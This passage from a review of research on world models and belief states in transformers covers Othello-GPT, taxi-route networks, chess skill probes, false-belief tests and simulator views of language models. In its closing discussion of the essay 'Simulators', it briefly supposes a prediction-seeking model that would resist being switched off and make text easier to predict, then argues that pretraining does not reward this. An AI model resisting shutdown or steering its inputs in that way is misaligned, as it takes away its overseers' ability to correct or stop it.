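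The updating rule works one symbol at a time, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a single-layer transformer handles this on Mess3. Its attention starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. In one version of the source, a symbol's weight fell by 45 per cent with each step back. The resulting sums form a different fractal from the belief states, and the feed-forward layer then converts these sums into the belief states.

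This network recomputes its belief from the earlier symbols at each position instead of updating the previous belief. That suits Mess3, where symbols matter less the older they are. In the even process, a 0 from a hundred symbols ago matters as much as a recent one if only 1s have followed it.

A belief state for a complicated world could also be far too large for a network. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden sources side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens. A joint belief state over the sources varies in 242 dimensions, but separate belief states for each need only ten in total. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the trained transformer's activations. When random tokens replaced some of the real ones, separate beliefs were no longer fully accurate. The networks' activations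 still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then expanded later if the noise was strong. Recurrent networks, the family that includes cmix's LSTM, partly did the same.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, added an intervention. They trained transformers on two sources that respond to each other's outputs. They call these sources agents, but the sources are small random machines without goals. Linear probes recovered a separate belief state for each source, with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing one of the two beliefs with a belief from another sequence moved the network's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to those of an ideal observer with the substituted belief, so the network did use the state in this case. The method did not work well with some other sources.

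### Language models reading random letters

All these networks had been trained on the source in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters, each from one of 40 hidden sources, 30 of which they had newly designed. The models had to infer both the source and its current state from the prompt.

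Late in the prompt, linear regressions recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. Balcells and colleagues also wrote different belief states into the activations at the last ten positions. Doing this in the later layers shifted the models' predictions toward those the new belief implied, while writing in random beliefs had no such effect.

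Yet the models' predictions were no better than a short window allows. For a typical source, Qwen3.5-9B was about as accurate as the best predictor with a window of four or five letters. The longest window it matched on any source was 11 letters. Activations inside the models usually gave better predictions than the final output, so the models apparently fail to use some of the information they contain.

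The high R² values may also exaggerate how much of a state the models track. Balcells and colleagues repeated the analysis with sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. In three of the four families of sources, the regression still recovered much of what the belief-updating rule gives for the latest letters. For most sources, it did better on real sequences, by a margin that roughly followed the theory, which is evidence that the models track something beyond the last letter. But the effect on predictions could come from the part of the belief state that fixes the next-letter probabilities. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions.

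### Training a transformer to keep a state

Next-token training doesn't guarantee a compact state, even in theory. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that attention can look up any earlier token, so a transformer doesn't need to condense the past into one list of numbers. The information an ideal predictor needs can stay spread across earlier positions.

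Their method, NextLat, adds a small second network during training. This network predicts the transformer's final activations at the next position from its final activations at the current position and the token that actually comes next. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both this prediction and the next-token prediction are perfect, the activations are a belief state, meaning they contain everything the past reveals about the future. The transformer gets the probabilities of the next token from the current activations, and the second network gets the next activations from the current ones and that token. Repeating these two steps gives the probability of any continuation.

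The table compares three ways of training transformers on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan: ordinary next-token training, NextLat, and multi-token prediction, in which a network predicts several future tokens at once.

| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | NextLat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal next turns on ordinary routes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
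| Effective number of dimensions in the activations | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Valid routes despite forced detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |

The models differ considerably despite their perfect scores in the first row. A model should continue two routes in the same way if they end at the same intersection and have the same destination, but the model trained on next-token prediction did so only 65 per cent of the time. NextLat improved this to 71 per cent, which is still far from a consistent map. Multi-token prediction handled detours as well as NextLat and used nearly as few dimensions, so those two improvements don't depend on predicting activations.

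Another experiment is closer to the even process. The network had to track the arrangement of five objects through a series of shuffles, every one of which matters. After training on series of 12 shuffles, two-layer transformers failed on longer ones, with or without NextLat. But the small second network, which gets its training targets from the transformer and updates its state one step at a time, was still more than 95 per cent accurate at 36 shuffles when it ran alone from the first position. It had learned an update rule that also worked for series longer than those in training.

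On ordinary text the benefits were slight. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, NextLat raised perplexity from 10.52 to 10.83, a loss increase of about 0.04 bits per token, and left average accuracy on standard benchmarks unchanged at 58.8 per cent. A version that predicted two steps ahead reached 59.2 per cent, with a perplexity of 10.88. Teoh and colleagues did not examine the structure of the learned activations, so it is unclear how close these models came to the belief states in the theorem.

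### Is predicting the next state enough?

In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) criticise LeNEPA, a related method that predicts the next internal state for series of measurements. They define a world model as something that can generate possible futures by running on its own outputs, which is a stricter requirement than having an internal state used for prediction. They tested small predictors on artificial series of numbers, and did not test NextLat or a language model.

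In one series, each value is 0.9 times the last plus random noise. Training on single steps found the coefficient almost exactly, at 0.9001. The average squared error was 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 sixteen steps ahead. Predicting with the true coefficient gives the same error, because the noise is unpredictable. The trained predictor returns only the average future, so generating a realistic one requires adding new noise at every step. This limitation applies less to NextLat, where the randomness is in the choice of token and the second network receives the chosen token.

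In the other main experiment, a point moves around a circle and the predictor sees only its horizontal position, with a little noise, so a single reading isn't enough to determine the point's direction. Two networks were trained to predict one step ahead and then used to forecast eight steps ahead. The network that used only the current reading had an error of 2.27, while the one that used the last eight readings had an error of 0.030. Training the second network on eight-step forecasts lowered its error only to 0.027, so nearly all the improvement came from the extra readings.

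Wang and colleagues could fix this predictor with a window because, without noise, two successive readings determine the point's position and direction. In the even process, a window of only 1s, however long, leaves the state uncertain.

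## A board-game model and a map model: Othello moves and taxi routes

A predictor that reads only a list of Othello moves has to work out the hidden state, which is the whole board rather than the single bit needed to track the even process. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour. A disc from the fifth move may change colour many times, and its colour can decide whether the fortieth move is legal, so Othello is hard for a predictor that sees only a fixed window of recent moves.

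Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or the board. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill had its own token. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

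On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. This test is lenient, because the network has to name only one legal move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. The total rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58, which adds about 0.1 bits to the loss on that move.

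### How far counting would get

An n-gram model could learn the openings from the same games. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts the size of the game tree at around 10^58 nodes. Over 60 moves, that means about nine continuations per position, which gives about 43 million possible sequences after eight moves, twice the number of training games. The first few moves offer fewer choices, so a table of complete openings would work until about the tenth move, after which nearly every game would differ from all the training games.

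A model like infini-gram would then fall back on the last few moves. These show which squares the players have just filled, but the same five moves can occur on many different boards, and a move that followed them in another game may be illegal in this one. Adding a list of filled squares to the context would prevent moves onto occupied squares, but predicting captures also requires the current colour of every disc, and a programmer who supplied that would again have written the world model by hand.

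Nobody seems to have published the illegal-move rate of an n-gram model or a lookup table on these games, so the size of the gap is unknown. The nearest case is from chess, where *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses n-gram models with at most four tokens of history and notes that they can return illegal moves because they don't take the board into account.

Li and colleagues tested whether their network had memorised whole games. They trained it on a new set of 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time. Even if all of these errors fell in the quarter of games that open with C5, the error rate there would be about 0.08 per cent. No training game shares its first move with those games, so recalling complete games can't explain the result. The test gives weaker evidence against memorisation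 of shorter fragments, because a run of moves from the middle of a C5 game may also occur after other openings, and different orders of play can lead to the same board.

### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues looked for a board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 25 per cent when applied to an untrained network. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself rather than read it from the network.

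In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Linear probes then reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for black and white. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so its label swaps after every ordinary move even if the disc stays black. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights on every other move, which it can't do.

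Always guessing the most common colour of each square at that point in the game is right 61.8 per cent of the time, and is the closest thing to a lookup baseline for the board. Some of the probe's accuracy is also easy to achieve, because discs never leave the board, so the list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied. Only the colours have to be worked out by tracking captures.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its internal representation of the board. For one square of a game in progress, they adjusted the activations from the middle layers onward until the probe classified that square as a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Another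 1,000 cases used altered boards that legal play can never produce, and which a table of past games would therefore not contain. The average for these was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

With the linear code, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board with a single addition. They pushed the activations in the direction of "mine" or "yours" and got 0.10 errors. They also found that the model's predictions don't depend only on the board. From about the middle of the game onward, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, because the remaining empty squares are increasingly likely to be legal moves. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

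Other researchers have found the same kind of board in other networks. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite work that found a linear board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, although the board was clearer in deeper transformers. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, cite a 2025 replication across architectures and training set-ups, and similar results for transformers trained on chess.

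Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of games. In one variant of Othello, players remove trapped discs from the board instead of changing their colour. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of this variant's board nearly as well as a probe trained on the variant itself. In another pair, the games had the same rules, but one scrambled which token stood for which square. After a rotation, the network's two board codes had a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random codes, so the form of the board code hardly depends on how tokens are assigned to squares.

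### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to replay a sixty-move game one move at a time. The captures at each move depend on the board before it, so a replay would take about as many layers as moves. The network must compute the state of the board some other way, and it seems to do much of this with rules that each cover a few squares.

Singh and colleagues describe a second-layer neuron, found in an earlier analysis, that follows such a rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. The rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

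They then searched for rules automatically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree used at most four tests of the board and the last move to reach a prediction. In one of the later layers, these trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). The network's accuracy stayed high when they replaced such neurons with the output of their trees, but fell sharply when they removed the neurons.

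In a finer test, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one capturing pattern at a time. Outside the centre of the board, the affected move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions, compared with 8 per cent when the same move was legal because of a different pattern. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the probability usually stayed above that threshold without them, so the rules found so far describe only part of the mechanism. They also point to circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow rules of this kind.

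A representation of the board built from hundreds of local rules still counts as a world model if the predictions follow it. Some researchers instead take Othello-GPT's local rules as evidence that it has a "bag of heuristics" and no coherent world model.

The local rules undermine the idea that the network discovered the general rules of Othello. A rule for A4 to D4 does not help with E5 to H5, so the network has to learn each one separately, and it should make errors in positions that the rules cover badly.

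### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a model has an internal board or map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, and play continues until the board is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will pick a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, yet it contains no information about the board.

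Their main case was a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as N or SW. They trained one network on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random routes. All three nearly always predicted a legal next turn. The network trained on the shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination.

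Vafa and colleagues then looked further ahead, using two tests that Teoh and colleagues later reused. In the first, they took pairs of routes to the same place and sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route. They then checked whether the network gave every turn in those continuations a probability above 1 per cent after the other route, and counted even one mismatch as a failure. In the second, they replaced some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones, to mimic detours, and checked whether the route was still valid. They also applied both tests to Li and colleagues' Othello networks.

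| Training data | Training sequences | Legal top prediction | Same continuations from the same state | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Othello, random games | 20 million | 99.99% | 98% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.11 million | 94.8% | 0% | 5% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 91 million | almost 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 2.9 million | almost 100% | 10% | 8% |
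| Manhattan, altered shortest routes | 31 million | almost 100% | 5% | 3% |

The Othello network trained on random games does well on all of these tests, so they don't weaken the best-known evidence for an internal board. The taxi network trained on random routes handles a moderate number of detours but often fails when there are many. When detours replaced three quarters of its turns, 74 per cent of routes were valid. This fell to 51 per cent when each detour was the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

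Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by this network's routes. They placed the intersections in their true locations and added a false street only when a generated route couldn't follow the real ones. Some streets on the resulting map run in impossible directions, and others would have to pass over their neighbours. As a control, they corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from these was much closer to the real map of Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

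### A good map and a lost position

A map drawn from a network's routes can look wrong even if the network contains a good map, because the network may fail to track its position. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the large network trained on random routes and concluded that it contains a good map but fails to track its position.

The researchers averaged the network's activations at each intersection to find a direction in activation space that represents it. By comparing new activations with these averages, they could identify the taxi's current position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. They then chose pairs of intersections one turn away from the destination, but on different sides of it, and replaced the direction representing the taxi's real position with the one for the other intersection.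 After this edit, the network predicted the correct turn from the substituted position in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It never predicted that turn without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of cases when they used random intersections.

The network represents the streets too, though less completely. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection and then a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6 per cent of streets. The network also represents the compass bearing of the destination. Removing this signal left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations.

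The errors arise because the network represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can be stronger, and the network may predict a turn that is legal only there. Many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

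The map-drawing test made slips more likely. Its destinations were typically 32 turns away, compared with 9 in training, and the network was often deep into a ride and still far from its goal, which almost never happened in training. The test of continuations has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the network had the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. In the 94 pairs that failed, the errors came later, in the continuations.

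Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the correct position to the activations after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent in the map-drawing test, and success under heavy detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Losing the position therefore explains part of the failures, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed with the position corrected. Their finding overturns the claim that this network has no accurate street map. The world model as a whole is still faulty, because updating the state is part of having one.

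The network with the faithful map has 1.5 billion parameters, but size wasn't the obstacle, because a network with 88 million, in the narrow 48-layer design that Teoh and colleagues used, made illegal turns on only 3.3 per cent of rides in the map-drawing test. Adding their NextLat training made the streets easier to read with a probe, raising its accuracy from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports that continuations on the Manhattan routes were more consistent with multi-token prediction.

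### Orbits and other new tasks

A network might use a world model for its own predictions and still be unable to apply it to anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

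They then trained it further to give the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. A search for formulas that fit its answers gave a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these laws, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't include the distance. The same search found Newton's law when the predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities.

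Part of the task was close to impossible, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and its orbit gives almost no information about that mass. The mass cancels out of the planet's own acceleration, and the planets in these simulations don't pull on one another. But this can't explain a force law that omits distance, because a predictor that had to guess the mass could still have learned that the force falls with the square of the distance.

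A network can predict planets' positions very well by fitting ellipses, without computing forces. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the kind of model a transformer learns depends on the training set-up. With a few simple built-in biases, a transformer with a long context learned a model like Kepler's, and one with a short context learned a model like Newton's. A long record of positions is enough to fit the shape of an orbit, while a short one favours working out how the motion changes from moment to moment.

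Vafa and colleagues also gave Othello networks new tasks that depend only on the board. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few examples, and checked whether different move lists that lead to the same board received the same label. The transformer scored 0.703 out of a perfect 1, and one with no earlier Othello training scored 0.708. Othello training raised the scores of two recurrent networks and two versions of the Mamba architecture, but it made all five networks worse at giving different boards different labels.

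The networks tended to treat different boards as the same when they had the same legal moves, which fits training that rewards distinctions that help predict moves. This is weaker evidence against Othello-GPT having a board model than it looks, because these networks' top predictions were legal only about 90 per cent of the time, and they may have represented the board less well to begin with. It does suggest that a representation of the board good enough for predicting moves may be hard to reuse for other purposes.

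### The three tests

Othello-GPT passes the first test when it is trained on random games, because a linear probe can read the board from its activations. It passes the second because editing that internal board changes its predictions. It also handles unfamiliar sequences, including those with a missing opening, frequent detours or impossible boards. Its clearest weakness is at the end of the game, where it assigns several per cent of its probability to illegal moves.

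The championship version does much worse. Even the nonlinear probes were wrong on at least 9.4 per cent of board squares, and the model fails almost completely under detours. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) took a network trained on real games and tested it on random ones. After 15 moves, its next move was legal only 88 per cent of the time.

The taxi network trained on random routes also passes the first two tests, but it often loses its position on long or unusual rides. The network trained on shortest routes has mixed results even on the first test. Vafa and colleagues' probe found the right intersection in 91 per cent of examples, but Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The difference may arise because taxi rides pass through some intersections far more often than others. Edits to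 the position worked reliably for only 14.9 per cent of intersections. Yet this network represents the bearing of its destination, and changing that bearing changes its route, so it can use direction to navigate even though it lacks a precise map.

In both domains, training on random data produced the better world model. The random sets are also the largest, but size can't be the whole reason, because the altered shortest routes outnumber the unaltered ones ten to one and gave no better results. Random games and routes reach odd situations that purposeful ones don't, where predictive shortcuts stop working.

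Most text is purposeful, like a championship game or a direct route, so a language model could predict it well and still have gaps in its world model that only unusual text reveals. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in 2024 language models. GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles when the clues fixed every place. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements after both sets in only 21 per cent of cases.

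## Predicting players and authors

A record of a championship game reflects the players as well as the board. Two people may choose different moves in the same position, so a predictor can lower its loss by inferring who is playing and how well. Similarly, the next word in a text depends partly on what the author knows and wants.

### A habit in rock-paper-scissors

Knoll and de Freitas used PAQ8, a context-mixing compressor, to build a very simple model of a rock-paper-scissors player. The model takes the player's moves as a string of letters, such as "rpprssrps", and predicts the next letter. An outer program then plays the move that beats the predicted one. Knoll and de Freitas say the program usually beats people, because people fall into patterns over many rounds, but they give no win rate.

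Suppose a player's first twelve moves are r, p, s, r, p, p, s, r, p, s, s, r. The last move is rock, and paper followed each of the three earlier rocks. A simple counting rule that adds one to each count gives paper a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 2/3, and rock and scissors 1/6 each. The outer program therefore plays scissors, which wins with probability 2/3 and loses with probability 1/6. If a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one, the program gains half a point per round on average. PAQ8 uses the same principle but blends many such counts.

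The counts record the player's habit but not their beliefs or aims. A player who notices the trap may play rock because they expect scissors. PAQ8 then records that rock followed rock, and will eventually predict rock if this keeps happening, but it has no representation of the reasoning behind the change. Its input also includes only the player's own moves, so it can't directly detect a habit such as switching after every loss.

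The goal of winning is only in the outer program. If a programmer changed its rule to play the move that loses to the prediction, the system would usually lose, even though the predictor was the same. Even the original rule isn't always the best way to win. If PAQ8 gives rock 40 per cent, scissors 39 and paper 21, the program plays paper and gains 0.01 points on average, while playing rock would gain 0.18.

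### Skill in a chess transformer

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked for a model of the players inside a learned predictor. He trained transformers to predict the next character in 16 million games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules, the board or the players' ratings. The larger transformer had 50 million parameters, and 99.8 per cent of its moves were legal.

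Karvonen's network also had an internal board. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 74.7 per cent for a network with random weights. Karvonen then edited the internal board to erase a piece that the network was about to move. After the edit, 92 per cent of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5 per cent without the edit. Games between people can therefore produce a good board model. The championship Othello network may have failed mainly for lack of data, since Karvonen's training set was more than a hundred times larger.

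Karvonen measured skill by the players' Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results. A probe estimated White's rating with an average error of 150 points, but the same kind of probe on a random network had an error of only 215, because most of the players had similar ratings. He therefore set an easier but more informative task, separating players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for one on the random network. A random network has learned nothing about chess, but its activations still contain the moves in scrambled form, so a probe can pick up some signs of skill from them.

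To test whether the network used its estimate, Karvonen averaged the network's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill" direction. He then had the network play 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. Subtracting the skill direction cut the network's win rate from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent, although nearly all its moves stayed legal. Adding the direction raised the win rate only to 72.3 per cent.

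Adding it had a much larger effect in games that started with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. A probe classified 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skill. The network had probably treated the random moves as beginners' play and predicted more bad moves. It could play better, but stronger moves would have been less accurate predictions of how those games would continue.

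This goes beyond a habit like playing paper after rock, because one estimate affects moves across many different positions. But the estimate covers only a trait of the player, not the player's beliefs or goals at a given moment.

### Working out who is writing

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that, while predicting the next word, language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author and of other people in the text. It also claims that these representations then affect the predictions.

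Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. One type of author believes a set of statements A, a second believes a set B, and a third believes both, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements that its author believes. He trained an LSTM (the kind of recurrent network that cmix contains) on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe at the fifth statement identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When he started the network from its average state for A-type articles, 89 per cent of the articles it generated were A-type.

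If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, 98 per cent is about the best any method could do. An author who believes everything will pick all five statements from the same set one time in sixteen. The resulting articles, about 2 per cent of the total, look as if a one-sided author wrote them.

In the training articles, the next statement comes from the same set as the last with probability 5/6. A table that counted pairs of consecutive statements would learn this, but only 19 per cent of the ten-statement articles it generated would stay within one set, compared with two thirds of the real ones. A table that used the last five statements could reach 64 per cent, but with ten statements in each set there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five, and the training articles contain only 50,000 examples. A programmer could reduce the possible sequences to 32 by replacing each statement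 with the letter of its set, but the LSTM had to find that grouping itself.

Real text has far more than three types of author. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the text that a base model learns to predict as a mixture over speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

Here u is the next utterance, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The term p(z | c) is a belief state over possible speakers. It is very broad when c contains only a few demographic details, and a long life story narrows it to something like one person.

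The formula describes the text, and a predictor can approximate the left-hand side without computing anything like z. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of dialogue. The base models had about the same average loss on human utterances as on their own, whereas the instruction-tuned models had much lower loss on their own. This is good evidence that instruction tuning moved the models away from the distribution of human dialogue. It doesn't show that base models infer who is speaking, because a table of word frequencies computed from a text would also have the same average loss on the original text as on text sampled from the table.

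Evidence from inside the models is more relevant. Kang and colleagues cite Lu and others, who trace the uniform voice of instruction-tuned models to an "assistant axis" in their activations, which persists even when the prompt assigns another persona. Kang and colleagues also find that base models can lose track of a person's state over a long conversation.

### What a character believes

A story may require a predictor to keep a character's belief separate from the facts. In the standard false-belief test, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and someone else moves the book to a basket. The predictor should expect John to look in the box, even though the book is in the basket.

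*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on 192 such passages, comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations as the final word. In half of the passages John sees the book being moved, so the right answer is the basket. Each passage mentions both locations twice, in varying order, so a predictor that always picks the original location, or always the one mentioned last, scores 50 per cent.

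The best models, all versions of OLMo-2 13B, scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. The 41 models averaged 56.4 per cent, and only 14 of them reliably responded to whether John had seen the move. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

Some of this success comes from a simpler cue, the word "thinks". Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested Pythia and OLMo-2 models at different points in training. The Pythia models, which had trained on far less text, stayed at chance whatever their size. By the end of the main pretraining stage, OLMo-2 7B and 13B were above chance on the false-belief passages, but only when the last sentence said where John "thinks" the book is. They were below chance when the sentence said where he "looks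 for" the book. The word "thinks" also made the original location more likely even when John had seen the move. People have the same bias, and Trott and colleagues found that its size in people falls within the range for language models.

Rivière and colleagues then asked about the character who moved the object and therefore always knows where it is. OLMo-2 13B still gave more probability to the old location when the other character had missed the move. The model responded to one character's ignorance but didn't reliably link it to the right character. Later training on instructions and human preferences helped most with the "looks for" version of the false-belief passages.

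These models are much weaker than the best ones of 2025. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored 25 percentage points higher than people on false-belief tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points lower. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before answering are more robust when researchers alter such tests, though it attributes most of the recent gains to more powerful models in general. All these systems had reinforcement learning after pretraining, so their scores are weaker evidence of what prediction alone produces.

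### How a network looks up a belief

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments from 2024 with two models of about seven billion parameters. Linear probes could decode the main character's belief and the true state of affairs separately, using the models' activations. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' answers, including on tasks not used to train the probes.

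Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out more of the mechanism in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, mainly by studying Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, Bob might fill one container with beer and Carla might fill another with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in her container. If asked what Bob believes is in Carla's container, it should answer "unknown" unless the story says that he could see her.

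The model seems to label each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. At the position of the word "coffee", it stores the labels of the matching character and container. When the model reads the question, attention uses the labels for Carla and her container to find the label "second drink", then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these two steps a lookback.

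They tested this with a second story, in which Carla came first and her drink was tea. They copied the activations from just before the answer in that story into the original one. Copying the later layers changed the answer to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word by then. Copying the middle layers changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activations there contained only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

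A sentence saying that Bob can see Carla triggers another lookback, which brings information about Carla into the model's answer about Bob. Swapping in the activations from such a sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink Bob would have seen. The model therefore appears to work out Bob's belief when asked, using what he did and what he could see. A compressor's match model, which only looks for repeated symbols, could not distinguish Bob's knowledge from Carla's.

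Prakash and colleagues analysed 80 stories at a time, all built from templates and all answered correctly, so their account covers how the model succeeds but not how often. Their models had also received instruction training. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms in other models, found attention heads in Pythia-1B that form during pretraining and help distinguish a fact from what somebody believes about it. Pretraining can evidently produce some of these mechanisms, but not enough to track who saw what, since Pythia models performed at chance on the stories about moved objects.

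### Whose goals are they?

Andreas's case is strongest for beliefs and weaker for desires. His main example of a desire comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly online. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, who wanted to be truthful, raised the share of true answers from about 38 to 58 per cent. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 per cent. The model may represent what the author wants, but a predictor that continues in the style of similar documents would also shift in these directions. Andreas says such experiments reveal only small parts of an agent's state.

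Even if a predictor represents a character's goal, the goal may belong only to the character, as in the operating-system view. The essay *Simulators*, published in 2022 under the name janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics, which have no goals even though they govern people who do. In the essay's terms, the model is a simulator, the characters are simulacra, and a good simulator can produce characters with any goals, including opposing goals in the same scene.

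The essay also argues against the idea that the model is an agent that wants to predict well. Such an agent would probably make text more predictable when it could and resist being switched off. Pretraining doesn't reward either behavior, because the training text is fixed and the model's own output never becomes part of it.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add an example from the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits all the answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a base model likewise keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation continues.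 They take no position on whether the network represents these characters internally.

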